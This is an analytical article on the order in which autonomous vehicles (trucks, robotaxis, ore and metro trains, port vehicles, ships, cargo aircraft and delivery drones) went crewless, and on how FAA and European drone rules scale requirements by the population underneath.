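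Time lost to weather also weakens the economic case for driverless trucks. Aurora aims to charge more than $2 a mile when it runs the truck itself, and more than 85 cents when a haulier owns the truck and pays only for the driving system, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese newswire report on its results. With 200 trucks, the company expects annual revenue of about $80 million. At $2 a mile, that would take 40 million miles a year, or about 550 miles per truck every day. A driver working alone might cover half that distance. If weather still stopped the trucks 40% of the time, each would have to average more than 900 miles on every usable day, or about 15 hours at 60 miles per hour.

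Driverless trucking has mostly lost money so far. Aurora took in $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $270 million, TTNews reports, after spending $211 million on research and development. Demand may not be the problem, since Hirschbach Motor Lines, a large American trucking company, has signed a preliminary agreement to add 500 Aurora trucks to its fleet in 2027 and 2028. But a taxi service can start earning in one part of one city. If Waymo's California rides in September brought in only $10 each, the company took in $15 million there that month, more than seven times Aurora's revenue for the quarter.

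Waymo once worked on both vehicles. It began testing trucks in 2017, and its freight arm, Waymo Via, hauled loads for customers with a safety driver aboard. In July 2023 Waymo shelved most of its trucking work to concentrate on taxis, citing the momentum and commercial opportunity it saw in ride-hailing. It kept a project with the truck maker Daimler to develop a truck with backup systems. The comparison is useful because one company had the same engineers and money behind both vehicles and chose taxis. Waymo gave a business reason rather than a safety one, but the two are hard to separate, since a vehicle that is harder to make safe takes longer to earn money.

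### From the oilfield to the interstate

Kodiak AI, Aurora's main American rival, took an approach closer to that of the mines. Since December 2024 it has run trucks with nobody in the cab for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. The trucks drive slowly on private industrial roads. By the end of September 2026, 37 customer trucks had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). Aurora's 440,000 miles at highway speed took perhaps 7,000 or 8,000 hours, so Kodiak has more than seven times as many driverless hours. Kodiak also has the better claim to being first to put heavy trucks into commercial service with nobody aboard, because it started five months before Aurora, though not on a public highway.

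A loaded truck at 9 metres per second (20 miles per hour) has about a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at highway speed. Like a mine, the oilfield also keeps most people out of the truck's way and out of sight of it, so Kodiak's first stage fits staging by consequence and staging by visibility equally well.

Kodiak's next stage is Interstate 45 between the Dallas and Houston areas, where it plans to haul freight for IKEA with an empty cab. In September 2026 the company said its trucks were completing the run without the observer taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Kodiak has said it will not remove the observer until it completes its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

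Kodiak tracks this work by publishing the percentage of claims and evidence in its safety case that it considers "materially complete", according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). The score rose from 84% in February to 93% at the end of August. By October 30 it was 99%, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026).

Kodiak's 99% measures how much of its own task list is finished, not how safe its trucks are. Kodiak writes the list and decides when an item is done, and the last 1% could be paperwork or the hardest claim to prove. Still, few developers of driverless vehicles have publicly committed to a launch condition as Kodiak has, and outsiders would know it had broken its own rule if it launched at 99%.

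On December 1 Kodiak published its first safety self-assessment since 2020, when it had ten trucks, each with a safety driver. The new one describes a method that estimates how likely different failures are and searches for risky situations in simulation. That day Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*, still described the company as nearing its highway debut. DTL Transport, a California haulier, has agreed to equip 75 of its own trucks with Kodiak's system and pay by the mile. The trucks are to run first between Dallas and El Paso and between Dallas and Atlanta, but the announcement gave no dates.

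Kodiak's finances suggest why it wants to leave the oilfield. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3 million, nearly four times the figure a year earlier (Wallace, 2026, *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*), but private industrial roads are a small market compared with the interstates.

### California's rules for heavy trucks

Most of the industry's engineers were in California, which for years let companies test driverless cars but not full-size freight trucks. Its rules excluded autonomous vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). In 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began allowing heavier ones, and Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

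A company needs one permit to test with a driver aboard, then another to test with nobody aboard, and then a third to deploy commercially. The DMV requires a heavy truck to complete 500,000 test miles at each test stage, ten times the distance for a car. This is a rare case of a regulator asking for more evidence because a failure could do more harm. Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles to June 2026 would not be enough to finish the second stage. Kodiak's permit, which Kodiak AI (2026) announced on August 14, covers only testing with a driver. The company used it in September to haul fresh produce for DTL between Fresno and Los Angeles.

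Days before the DMV issued the permits, the Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed. The union has long argued that a truck of up to 80,000 pounds needs a trained person aboard to handle emergencies, and that driverless trucks will destroy well-paid jobs. It backed two bills that would have required a human operator in heavy autonomous trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one in 2023 and the other in 2024, saying the DMV already had the power to regulate the trucks.

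Developers reply that software doesn't get tired or distracted, and that hauliers struggle to find enough drivers. Paxton agrees there is a shortage, and says long hours, hard work and the cost of qualifying make hiring difficult despite good wages. Developers also say California's ban pushed their investment to states such as Texas.

The union's safety argument is strongest for the period before a company has much evidence, when California's first permit already requires a driver. A permanent requirement is harder to defend on safety grounds alone, because it would apply however safe the trucks became. But the argument about jobs doesn't depend on the accident rate, so even an excellent safety record wouldn't answer it.

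California's ban can't explain why driverless trucks came later than robotaxis nationwide. Texas required no permit when Aurora launched there, so Aurora and Kodiak were free to remove the driver whenever they thought the truck was ready, but they still waited.

### What the order of arrival supports

On public roads, the claim that autonomy comes first where few people are looking fails. Robotaxis came before driverless trucks, even though they are more visible. Freight trucks pass plenty of motorists, but they draw less attention and their customers are other companies. Driverless trucks were ahead only on the industrial roads where Kodiak began.

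Consequence of failure explains the order better than public visibility does, since trucks carry far more energy than cars and went driverless later. The best evidence is Waymo's choice of roads. The company gave driverless rides on city streets for five years before it let the public ride on freeways, in November 2025. The car, the company and the degree of public attention stayed much the same, and the main change was speed. At 29 metres per second Waymo's car has five times the energy it has at 13, and it takes much longer to stop. Freeways are also harder for software because dangerous situations there are rare and develop quickly, so potential harm may not be the only reason for the delay.

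The lead of robotaxis over driverless trucks gives only limited support to the idea that companies stage autonomy by consequence of failure, because a company that cared only about consequence would probably not have started by carrying passengers among pedestrians. Waymo started there because people would pay for the ride and because the car could stop in a short distance when something went wrong. Driverless trucks also had a commercial case, but it depended on driving long hours in all weather and on a vehicle that truck makers had not yet built.

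## Did autonomy reach freight by rail, port, sea and air before it reached passengers?

If companies staged autonomy by consequence, freight should have become crewless before passenger service in every kind of transport, because an ore train with nobody aboard puts fewer people at risk than a metro train full of commuters. Freight did come first on railways, but only by about a decade. Ports also automated freight early. At sea and in the air, crewless operation has made little progress for either freight or passengers.

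### Ore trains before metros

Driverless metros date from the early 1980s and Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains from 2018, so passengers seem to have come first on rails. But some driverless freight lines are much older. The Postal Museum's *10 Interesting Facts You Probably Didn’t Know About Mail Rail* calls London's underground post railway, which began running in December 1927, the first electric railway with driverless trains. It ran until 2003, according to Science Museum Group's *Post Office, (London) Railway*. But staff at the stations controlled the trains with levers, which is closer to remote driving than to autonomy.

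An ore railway in Labrador has a better claim to be first. *Automatic Freight Train Is Crewless*, an October 1962 article in the trade magazine Railway Signaling & Communications, described four trains of 18 cars that ran day and night for the Iron Ore Company of Canada with nobody aboard, shuttling along 5.7 miles of track between a mine and a crusher. An electric current in the rails controlled each train, and equipment beside the track interrupted the current at a set rate. At 75 interruptions a minute the train ran at 7.5 miles per hour, at 180 it ran at 30, and at 37.5 it braked. If the interruptions stopped, the emergency brakes came on, so a broken rail or a failed transmitter would halt the train.

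The trains could not detect a person on the track, so the locomotive rang its bell constantly and carried flashing beacons, and anyone on the ground could press a red stop button on its side. The line was about 650 miles north of Montreal, so few people were likely to be nearby. Visitors expected labour and politics to be bigger obstacles than engineering to copying the system. A decade later Mellitt (1973), in *Fully-Automated Freight Trains*, counted only two mineral railways in North America that ran without crews.

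Driverless passenger service followed in places nearly as closed off. Tampa's airport opened driverless shuttles between its buildings in 1971. A line in Kobe, Japan, began service in 1981, and Yamamoto and Nakazumi (2012), in *An Update of the ATS and AFC Systems for Kobe Portliner*, call it the first driverless system of its type, although Tampa's was older. Lille, France, opened a driverless metro in 1983. After a year, its first line needed only 170 staff, according to Railway Gazette International's *Lille's Unmanned Metro Celebrates First Birthday* (1984).

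By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one fully automated metro line, up from 13 in 2000. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from UITP, the international association of public transport operators, gives the total length of these lines as 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro track. Riyadh has since opened the longest driverless network, at 176 km, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros*.

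Metros fit neither explanation of the order well, because thousands of people see them every day and a collision could injure hundreds. The strongest evidence for staging by consequence is that operators began with small trains. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) found that by then three quarters of automated track carried trains for 300 passengers or more. But small new lines were also the cheapest place to try the technology, so starting there isn't clear evidence of caution.

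### Why a metro was easier than a goods train

Railway engineers grade automation from 0 to 4 according to which of the crew's jobs a machine has taken over. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists those jobs, including keeping trains apart, controlling speed, watching the track and handling emergencies. Signalling keeps trains apart and controls their speed on many lines that still have drivers. At Grade 2 the train also accelerates and brakes by itself, but a person in the cab watches for obstacles. At Grade 4 the train needs no staff aboard.

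Watching the track is the hardest of these jobs to automate, and metro operators mostly avoided it by keeping people and objects off the track. They built lines in tunnels or on viaducts and put doors along the platform edge that open only when a train is there. UITP found that 77% of stations on automated lines had such doors by 2018, and that most of the others relied on sensors that detect someone on the track. Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025), in *RailGoerl24*, compare these metros to horizontal lifts, which need no cameras to look out for people. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) says that most driverless trains have almost no autonomy, meaning that they decide very little for themselves. They still have a lot of autonomy in the sense that they are allowed to run without a driver.

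Ordinary railways have level crossings and long unfenced stretches, and trains cannot stop quickly. A passenger train at 100 km/h needs about 390 metres to stop if it brakes at 1 m/s², which is hard braking for a train. In German field tests, drivers typically spotted a person on the track at 240 metres by day and at less than 60 metres at night. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) reports those tests, along with accident data from one European region where drivers avoided only about 12% of collisions.

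That human baseline is low enough that software might beat it fairly soon. European rules let a regulator approve a camera system by comparing it with a human driver, but researchers have published few measurements of drivers. To help fill this gap, a German project put 43 train drivers in simulators and timed 711 reactions to cubes on or beside the track. The published results don't include how many cubes the drivers missed, which a regulator would also want to know.

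Railways could fence their main lines instead, but *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) judges that the cost would not be justified. Driverless freight on shared lines has therefore stayed at the trial stage. ProRail, which manages the Dutch network, began a year of tests on a freight line in October 2025. According to RailMarket's *ProRail begins one-year autonomous freight train testing on Betuweroute*, the locomotive pulled no commercial cargo and a test team rode in the cab throughout. *Results of automatically stabling* (2026), from the EU's rail research programme, Europe's Rail, describes a fully automated stabling trial with a converted Dutch passenger train. Stabling means parking a train between services, after its passengers have left, so here the railway did begin with the task where a failure would do less harm. The programme's target for driverless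 trains on main lines is 2030.

### Rio Tinto's ore trains

Rio Tinto's driverless train system, AutoHaul, falls between a metro and a main line. The company owns the railway and the trains, and the Pilbara is nearly empty, but the track is far too long to enclose. Rio Tinto delivered its first load of ore by driverless train in July 2018 and completed the rollout that December. According to Resources Review, the system has close to 200 locomotives on more than 1,700 km of track, and the average round trip is about 800 km. Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* reports that the trains pass over 42 public level crossings.

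A failure could do enormous damage. One train carries roughly 28,000 tonnes of ore, and at 60 km/h the ore alone has about 250 times the kinetic energy of a loaded truck on a highway. Few people are exposed except at the crossings and where maintenance crews are working.

Rio Tinto's driverless trains had two accidents in 2024. In February about 30 wagons derailed near the port of Dampier, without injuring anyone. In May a train hit stationary wagons, damaging 22 wagons and three locomotives. Rio Tinto said that nobody was in the immediate vicinity, but the Mining and Energy Union said that five people were working on stationary equipment further down the line, according to OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment*. Crewed trains have hit stationary ones too. ATSB's *Ore train collision near Cloncurry final report* (2026), from Australia's transport safety investigator, describes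 a freight train in Queensland that hit the rear of another, which had stopped more than 300 metres short of its correct position.

### Container yards

The container terminal operator ECT put driverless vehicles to work in Rotterdam in 1993. They are flat, cabless platforms that carry containers between the quay cranes and the stacking cranes in the yard. A central computer assigns their routes, and they find their position from markers buried in the paving. Rotterdam's terminals now run several hundred of them, and Hamburg and several Chinese ports have similar systems.

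A loaded vehicle can weigh 60 tonnes, more than a highway truck, but at 6 metres per second it has only about a fourteenth of the truck's kinetic energy. The fence keeps the public out, so the vehicles don't need to recognise pedestrians or predict what cyclists will do. When technicians need to go in, the terminal can close their part of the yard to traffic. Trucks from outside collect their containers in a separate area and never share a lane with the driverless vehicles.

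Few outsiders see these yards, so they fit the visibility claim as well as the consequence claim. But fenced yards on the American East Coast still rely on crews for much of the same work. The dockworkers' union there, the International Longshoremen's Association, has negotiated contracts that restrict fully automated equipment.

### Ships

Regular commercial voyages without a crew have proved hard to achieve, even though a failure on the open sea would usually endanger few people. The best-known attempt was the Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland, built by the fertiliser company Yara with the technology firm Kongsberg. The shipping news site gCaptain reported a plan to start with a crew and reach full autonomy by 2022. In April 2022 the ship began carrying fertiliser, with a crew, between a factory in Porsgrunn and the port of Brevik. Kongsberg later said it was scheduled to sail three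 days a week. Another Norwegian company, Asko, has two smaller autonomous-capable freight vessels.

The shipowners' association BIMCO (2022) describes inland barges that travel between the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany while skippers steer them remotely from offices ashore. Remote control saves on wages, and a ship designed without a bridge or living quarters has more room for cargo. But these barges do not count as autonomous, because a person still steers them.

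A cargo ship can kill people with no connection to it. In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and brought down a bridge in Baltimore, killing six road workers. The ship had a crew, and a mayday call from the pilots gave police time to stop traffic. A controller ashore might have made the same call if the link to the ship had survived the power failure.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships in May 2026. According to *New international framework will regulate ships* (IMO, 2026), the code took effect on 1 July as voluntary guidance, and IMO expects a binding version to enter into force in 2032. The code applies only to cargo ships, so in this case regulators put freight first. A ship's master remains responsible for the ship even when ashore. The code also covers autonomous ships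 with people aboard, according to *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (NUS Centre for International Law), so a ship that complies is not necessarily crewless.

### Cargo aircraft

Military freight flew without a pilot aboard before commercial freight did. From December 2011 the US Marines supplied outposts in Afghanistan with K-MAX helicopters that followed programmed routes while an operator supervised from the ground. The Chinese parcel company SF Express backed a pilotless version of a utility biplane. The pilotless version first flew in 2018 and can carry about 1.5 tonnes. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a small cargo plane, with nobody aboard. A remote pilot supervised the demonstration flight.

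Supporters argue that a crash would kill fewer people if nobody were aboard, because the people who die in air crashes are usually on the aircraft. If every crash of a small cargo plane killed its one pilot, and one crash in 20 also killed one person on the ground, 20 crashes would kill 21 people. Without pilots aboard, they would kill one, so uncrewed planes could crash 21 times as often and kill the same number of people. But all the victims would then be on the ground, where deaths would be 21 times as frequent as before. People on the ground gain little from the flight and never agreed to the risk, which is a good reason to limit their risk separately instead of adding all the deaths together.

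That calculation also leaves out the risk of hitting other aircraft, which carrying only freight does not reduce. A four-tonne Caravan flying at 80 metres per second has about 13 megajoules of kinetic energy, nearly as much as the highway truck, and a collision with an airliner could kill hundreds. Pilots are supposed to look out for other traffic, so an uncrewed aircraft needs sensors to do this instead, and a safe plan for when its radio link fails.

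Autonomy may not have to reach freight before it reaches passengers. China certified EHang's pilotless two-seat aircraft in October 2023, and in March 2025 it gave two operators permission to sell flights. The operators were to begin with sightseeing trips at set locations, where they can choose the route and clear the landing site.

### Control of the surroundings

The dates follow the surroundings more closely than the cargo.

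| First service without a crew | Carries | Who can get in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Labrador ore train, 1962 | Freight | Mine staff |
| Tampa airport shuttle, 1971 | Passengers | Almost nobody |
| Kobe city line, 1981 | Passengers | Almost nobody |
| Rotterdam container vehicles, 1993 | Freight | Terminal staff |
| Mine trucks, 2008 | Freight | Trained staff in fitted vehicles |
| AutoHaul, 2018 | Freight | Road users at level crossings |
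| Waymo's taxis, 2020 | Passengers | Anyone |

Freight and passengers alternate in the table, but nearly all the early machines worked where an operator controlled who and what could get in their way. This pattern is partly circular, because companies often built that control in order to automate. Kobe and Lille, for example, laid new lines for driverless trains. The better predictor may be whether the operator can afford control. An operator can afford platform doors on a few kilometres of busy metro, but not a fence along every line of a national rail network.

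Control of the track is not enough by itself to bring full automation. By UITP's definition, every metro has track that no other traffic uses, yet 89% of metro track was not fully automated in 2023. Converting an old line while trains are running on it is difficult, and UITP expected conversions to supply less than 7% of future growth. London's Docklands Light Railway runs automatically but keeps a member of staff aboard to close the doors and deal with emergencies, according to City Monitor. In the Pilbara, ATSB (2024) recorded that BHP's ore trains still had crews in March 2024, more than five years after Rio Tinto had removed crews from its trains. BHP used driverless trucks in the same region, so it was not opposed to automation in general.

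Waymo's taxis are the hardest exception to explain, because they went driverless before highway trucks and main-line trains even though city streets are about the least controlled place a vehicle can work. Stopping distance accounts for much of this. A taxi at city speed can avoid hitting people by stopping quickly, and a metro operator can avoid it by keeping the track clear, but a train on an open line or a truck on a wet highway often can't rely on either. Stopping distance explains less about ships, since radar usually gives them plenty of warning in open water. They still need someone to repair the engine and deal with a fire, and until 2026 there was no international code for sailing without a crew.

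## How do drone delivery rules depend on who is underneath?

American and European aviation authorities decide what a small drone may do largely by how many people are below it, which is an unusually explicit form of staging by consequence. Small drones are the clearest exception to the pattern seen with mine trucks, trains and taxis, where companies mostly chose the order in which vehicles went crewless and regulators wrote the rules afterwards.

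### From line of sight to air carrier

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, describes its approach to drones as "phased" and "incremental" in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. The first phase was Part 107, the rule for small commercial drones, which took effect in 2016. It covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), generally limits them to 400 feet (about 120 metres), and requires the pilot to keep them in sight. At first it also banned flights over people who weren't taking part in the operation.

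The FAA eased that ban with *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021), which sorts drones partly by how badly they could injure someone on the ground. A drone that hits a person may transfer no more than 15 joules under the stricter of the rule's two energy limits, or 34 joules under the looser one. Drones that meet only the looser limit must keep away from open-air crowds.

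A delivery drone would struggle to meet either limit. Wing, a sister company of Waymo, flies a drone that weighs about 6 kg loaded and cruises at about 29 metres per second, so it has roughly 2,600 joules of kinetic energy. Its light body would crumple and pass on only part of that energy to a person, but probably still far more than 34 joules. A company that wants to fly parcels over houses therefore has to show that its drones rarely fall.

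Flying a drone out of the pilot's sight requires a waiver from the FAA. The agency had approved more than 1,000 by December 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. One pipeline operator may need 20 waivers to keep its inspections going, according to *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots.

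A company needs a Part 135 certificate, the kind charter airlines hold, to carry other people's goods for payment beyond the pilot's sight, because these waivers don't allow it. Wing received the first one for drones in April 2019, and UPS, Amazon and Zipline followed. The FAA then has to exempt each company from rules that assume a pilot is aboard, such as the requirement to carry a flight manual in the aircraft. Each exemption has its own conditions, so what a company may do depends on the terms it negotiated.

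### What Part 108 would change

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a standing rule, Part 108, to replace most of this case-by-case permission. The company, rather than the individual pilot, would be responsible for safety. A "flight coordinator", who would not need a pilot's certificate, could monitor several drones at once through simplified controls. The proposal would therefore let drones fly more autonomously as well as farther.

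The FAA's proposed rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) would offer two kinds of approval, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). A permit would cover lower-risk work, and the FAA expects to issue permits promptly. A certificate would cover heavier drones, larger fleets and denser areas. To get one, a company would need a formal safety management system, an approved training programme and validation tests.

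Permits would allow heavier drones only where fewer people live. A delivery drone could weigh up to 55 pounds and fly over moderately populated areas, while a crop-spraying drone could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) but only fly where hardly anyone lives. A company could have 100 delivery drones in the air on a permit but only 10 sprayers. With a certificate, delivery drones could weigh up to 110 pounds. The fleet limit restricts the total number of flights over people and the damage from a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many copies of a system fail in the same way, but it doesn't make any single crash less harmful.

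The proposal sorts the ground into five categories by population density. Pilot Institute gives the thresholds below, and each category from the third up also includes the requirements of the one before it.

| Category | People nearby | Main added requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No group of 10 or more within a mile | Keep 50 feet from people not taking part |
| 2 | A group of 10 or more within a mile | No unlicensed radio links |
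| 3 | A group of 25 or more within a mile | Plan flights so that they don't conflict with other drones |
| 4 | A group of 100 or more within half a mile | Hold an operating certificate |
| 5 | A group of 2,500 or more within half a mile | Detect and avoid aircraft that don't broadcast their position |

The FAA would take its population figures from LandScan USA, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory dataset, according to Autonomy Global (2025). LandScan divides the country into squares about 90 metres across. If a "group" means the people in one square, then 25 people is about 3,000 per square kilometre and 100 people is about 12,000. Many American suburbs would then fall into Category 2 or 3, where a permit is enough. Category 5 would need about 300,000 per square kilometre, a density found in practice only in a few city centres during working hours.

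A density map can't show the crowd at a Saturday football match in a quiet suburb. The proposal covers such cases with a separate ban on flights over large open-air gatherings, such as concerts and crowded parks, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The rule isn't final. The FAA had received more than 3,000 comments by October 2025, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). It then missed the April 2026 deadline set by a presidential order. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported on 3 December that the White House had been reviewing the final version since 10 July. Congress's deadline is 7 December.

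### The European method

Europe's method for assessing drone flights, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), scores risk on the ground and risk in the air separately. A group of national aviation authorities developed it, and the European Union's aviation safety agency adopted the current version in 2025. It applies to flights that are too risky for the EU's simplest rules but don't need airliner-style certification.

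The operator first works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the density of people below. A drone up to 3 metres across and no faster than 35 metres per second is in class 3 where there are fewer than 5 people per square kilometre. The class rises by one at 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 people per square kilometre. A parachute that softens the impact lowers the class by one or two, and so does evidence that most people in the area would be indoors.

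The operator then finds the air risk class, from a to d, which reflects how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft. Airspace separated from other traffic is usually class a, and airspace around a major airport is class d.

The two classes together give an assurance level from I to VI. At the lowest levels the regulator accepts much of what the operator declares, while at the highest an outside body has to check the design and the evidence. Each level also corresponds to a tolerable rate of losing control of the drone, from once in 10 flight hours at level I to once in a million at level VI.

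Take a drone like Wing's, about 1.5 metres across, flying below 120 metres and away from airports:

| | Farmland | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| **People per square kilometre** | 30 | 2,000 |
| **Ground risk class** | 4 | 6 |
| **Air risk class** | b | c |
| **Assurance level** | III | V |
| **Tolerable loss of control** | Once in 1,000 hours | Once in 100,000 hours |

The suburb needs a drone a hundred times as reliable as the farmland does because a crash in the suburb is much more likely to hit someone. For a rough calculation, suppose that a falling drone kills anyone within an area of 50 square metres. The suburb has one person for every 500 square metres, so about one crash in 10 would kill somebody. The farmland has one person for every 33,000 square metres, so about one crash in 670 would. At the tolerable rates in the table, both places would have roughly one death per million flight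 hours, the method's target.

Mitigations can narrow the difference. If the operator fits a parachute and shows that most residents are under a roof, the suburban flight can drop from ground class 6 to class 4. Based on ground class alone, it would then need only level III, like the farmland flight without mitigations. But air class c requires at least level IV whatever is on the ground, so a better parachute wouldn't lower the level further. The operator would have to show that the flight is less likely to meet an aircraft, for example with data showing that few aircraft fly low in that area.

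Europe's air score still depends partly on population. Below 500 feet, away from airports and controlled airspace, the default air class is b over countryside and c over towns. An authority can require a higher class where low-level air traffic is heavy.

### Zipline, Wing and Amazon

Zipline, an American company, began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016. A catapult launches the drone, which flies a programmed route, drops its package by parachute and returns. Staff at the base supervise the flights, but nobody along the route can take over. The service therefore met the test for autonomy four years before Waymo's taxis did.

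The medical benefit explains why Zipline started in Rwanda better than low risk to people on the ground does. Rwanda has about 500 people per square kilometre, one of the highest densities in Africa. Zipline's long-range drone weighs about 20 kg and has a wingspan of a little over 3 metres, so on the European scale it would get a ground risk class of 6 or 7 over average Rwandan countryside, no better than Wing's smaller drone over a suburb. But Rwanda is hilly, a bleeding patient can't wait, and the drones reached hospitals more than an hour sooner than vehicles on the roads could have. The government also wanted the service, and Rwanda's president launched it in front of the press, so Zipline wasn't avoiding public attention.

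Wing ran trials in a suburb of Canberra in 2018, where residents complained about the noise, and started in the suburbs of Dallas in 2022. Amazon began later that year in Lockeford, a small farming town in California, and in College Station, Texas, and then moved to the edge of Phoenix. Its current drone weighs about 38 kg loaded, six times as much as Wing's. Under the proposed rule, Amazon would need a certificate to keep flying it, no matter how few people were underneath.

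By their own counts, Zipline had made about two million deliveries by early 2026 and Wing about 750,000. Zipline also reports more than 100 million miles flown without a serious injury. American road traffic kills about 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so a vehicle with the same death rate would have a better than one-in-four chance of killing nobody over that distance. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a record without any is stronger evidence of safety than a record without deaths, but the injury record comes only from Zipline.

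Most of the known crashes damaged property without seriously hurting anyone. In 2022 a Wing drone landed on overhead power lines in Queensland and cut off power to about 2,000 customers. In 2021 an Amazon drone crashed during tests in Oregon and started a fire that burned about 25 acres of scrub.

Amazon has twice had two drones crash within minutes of each other. In December 2024 two fell during tests in light rain. Their laser sensors misread the height, and the software cut the motors about 60 metres up because it registered a landing. In October 2025 two drones making deliveries near Phoenix hit the boom of the same construction crane. These look like common-cause failures, and they are the best argument for limiting fleet size as well as drone weight. An assessment of one drone over one suburb treats every crash as a separate accident, but a hundred drones with the same faulty software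 might all fall in the same rain shower.

Companies gained much of this experience on terms that the new rule might not match. In *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, Zoldi reports that specialists at an industry meeting described a substantial gap between the flights the FAA already approves and those the proposal would allow. They were concerned about the density categories, among other provisions. They may have a point, because a company's years of safe flights under its own exemption are better evidence about its drone than a population map is. But that evidence applies to one company's drone, and a standing rule also has to cover newcomers with no flight record.

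### Who gives way?

The main dispute over the proposed Part 108 is about people in other aircraft. Part 107 requires a drone to give way to every other aircraft, but Part 108 would give drones priority over some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

Most aircraft around large airports carry ADS-B Out, a device that broadcasts the aircraft's GPS position, height and speed at least once a second. A drone with a receiver, called ADS-B In, can pick up the signal from miles away and move aside. Most of the FAA's waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight rely on this system.

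Some aircraft don't broadcast their position. Gliders and balloons may lack the electrical system to power a transmitter. Crop dusters and some helicopters don't have to carry one if they stay at low altitude, outside the airspace where it is required, and police and military aircraft may switch theirs off for sensitive missions. Under the proposal, these aircraft would keep priority over drones when taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, in the busiest controlled airspace, and over Category 5 areas. Elsewhere at low altitude, they would have to give way to drones.

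A pilot can only give way to something they can see. Suppose a light aircraft flying at 50 metres per second approaches Wing's drone head-on, and the pilot notices the drone at 500 metres, which may be optimistic for an object 1.5 metres across. They would meet in about six seconds. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see a hazard, recognise it and turn away. On these assumptions, the pilot would be legally required to give way despite being less able to do so than the drone.

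A delivery drone hitting a helicopter could cause severe harm. American rules require large helicopters, but not small ones, to withstand hitting a one-kilogram bird. Wing's drone is six times as heavy as that bird and contains a battery and motors. Two well-known drone collisions, with an army helicopter near New York in 2017 and a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles in 2025, ended safely, but both involved hobby drones of less than 1.5 kg.

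Population density is a poor guide to this danger, because the people most likely to die are in the aircraft. Crop dusters fly a few metres above fields, most of which the proposal would put in Category 1 or 2, where drones face the lightest requirements. *Beyond Line of Sight*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this its main criticism, arguing that ground risk and collision risk are separate problems and that linking them leads to too much regulation in some places and too little in others. The FAA's proposal would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but only in the busiest controlled airspace and over Category 5 areas. CSIS would require it wherever a drone has a meaningful chance of meeting one.

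Part 108 stages autonomy by consequence fairly well for people on the ground but poorly for people in the air. The European method reduces this problem because a flight over an empty field can still get a high air-risk score, which raises the reliability required of the whole operation.

Pilots' groups have objected strongly to the idea, including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which says it represents 300,000 people (AOPA, 2025). Unions have also objected. The helicopter industry's association supports drones in shared airspace only if safety stays at least as good as it is now, according to Huber's article in its magazine, *Solving the BVLOS Challenge*. In 2022 an advisory committee recommended that aircraft without a transmitter yield to drones. The FAA told GAO that this overlooked low-flying aircraft without one and police and defence missions that switch theirs off. The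 FAA's own proposal added exceptions around airports and dense areas but gave drones much the same priority elsewhere.

### What the auditors found

GAO interviewed about two dozen groups, including pilots' associations, drone companies and researchers. Drone companies said ADS-B In is the most effective tool available for detecting aircraft that broadcast their position. Pilots' groups wanted every drone to also carry a second sensor to detect aircraft that don't.

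The auditors found weaknesses in every option. Hills can block ADS-B signals at low altitude, and too many aircraft could saturate the frequency. Cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds, microphones pick up wind and road noise, and ground radar has a short range and is hard to move. The FAA had written standards for a simpler beacon that aircraft without ADS-B could carry, but no manufacturer had produced one.

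The FAA eventually wants drones and crewed aircraft to share their positions with each other. GAO found that the FAA had not decided who would do what to make this happen, or by when. GAO recommended clear roles and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. This matters for Part 108 because the proposed priority rule would work best if nearly all aircraft broadcast their positions, and the FAA does not yet have a detailed plan to achieve that.

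### The case for the proposal

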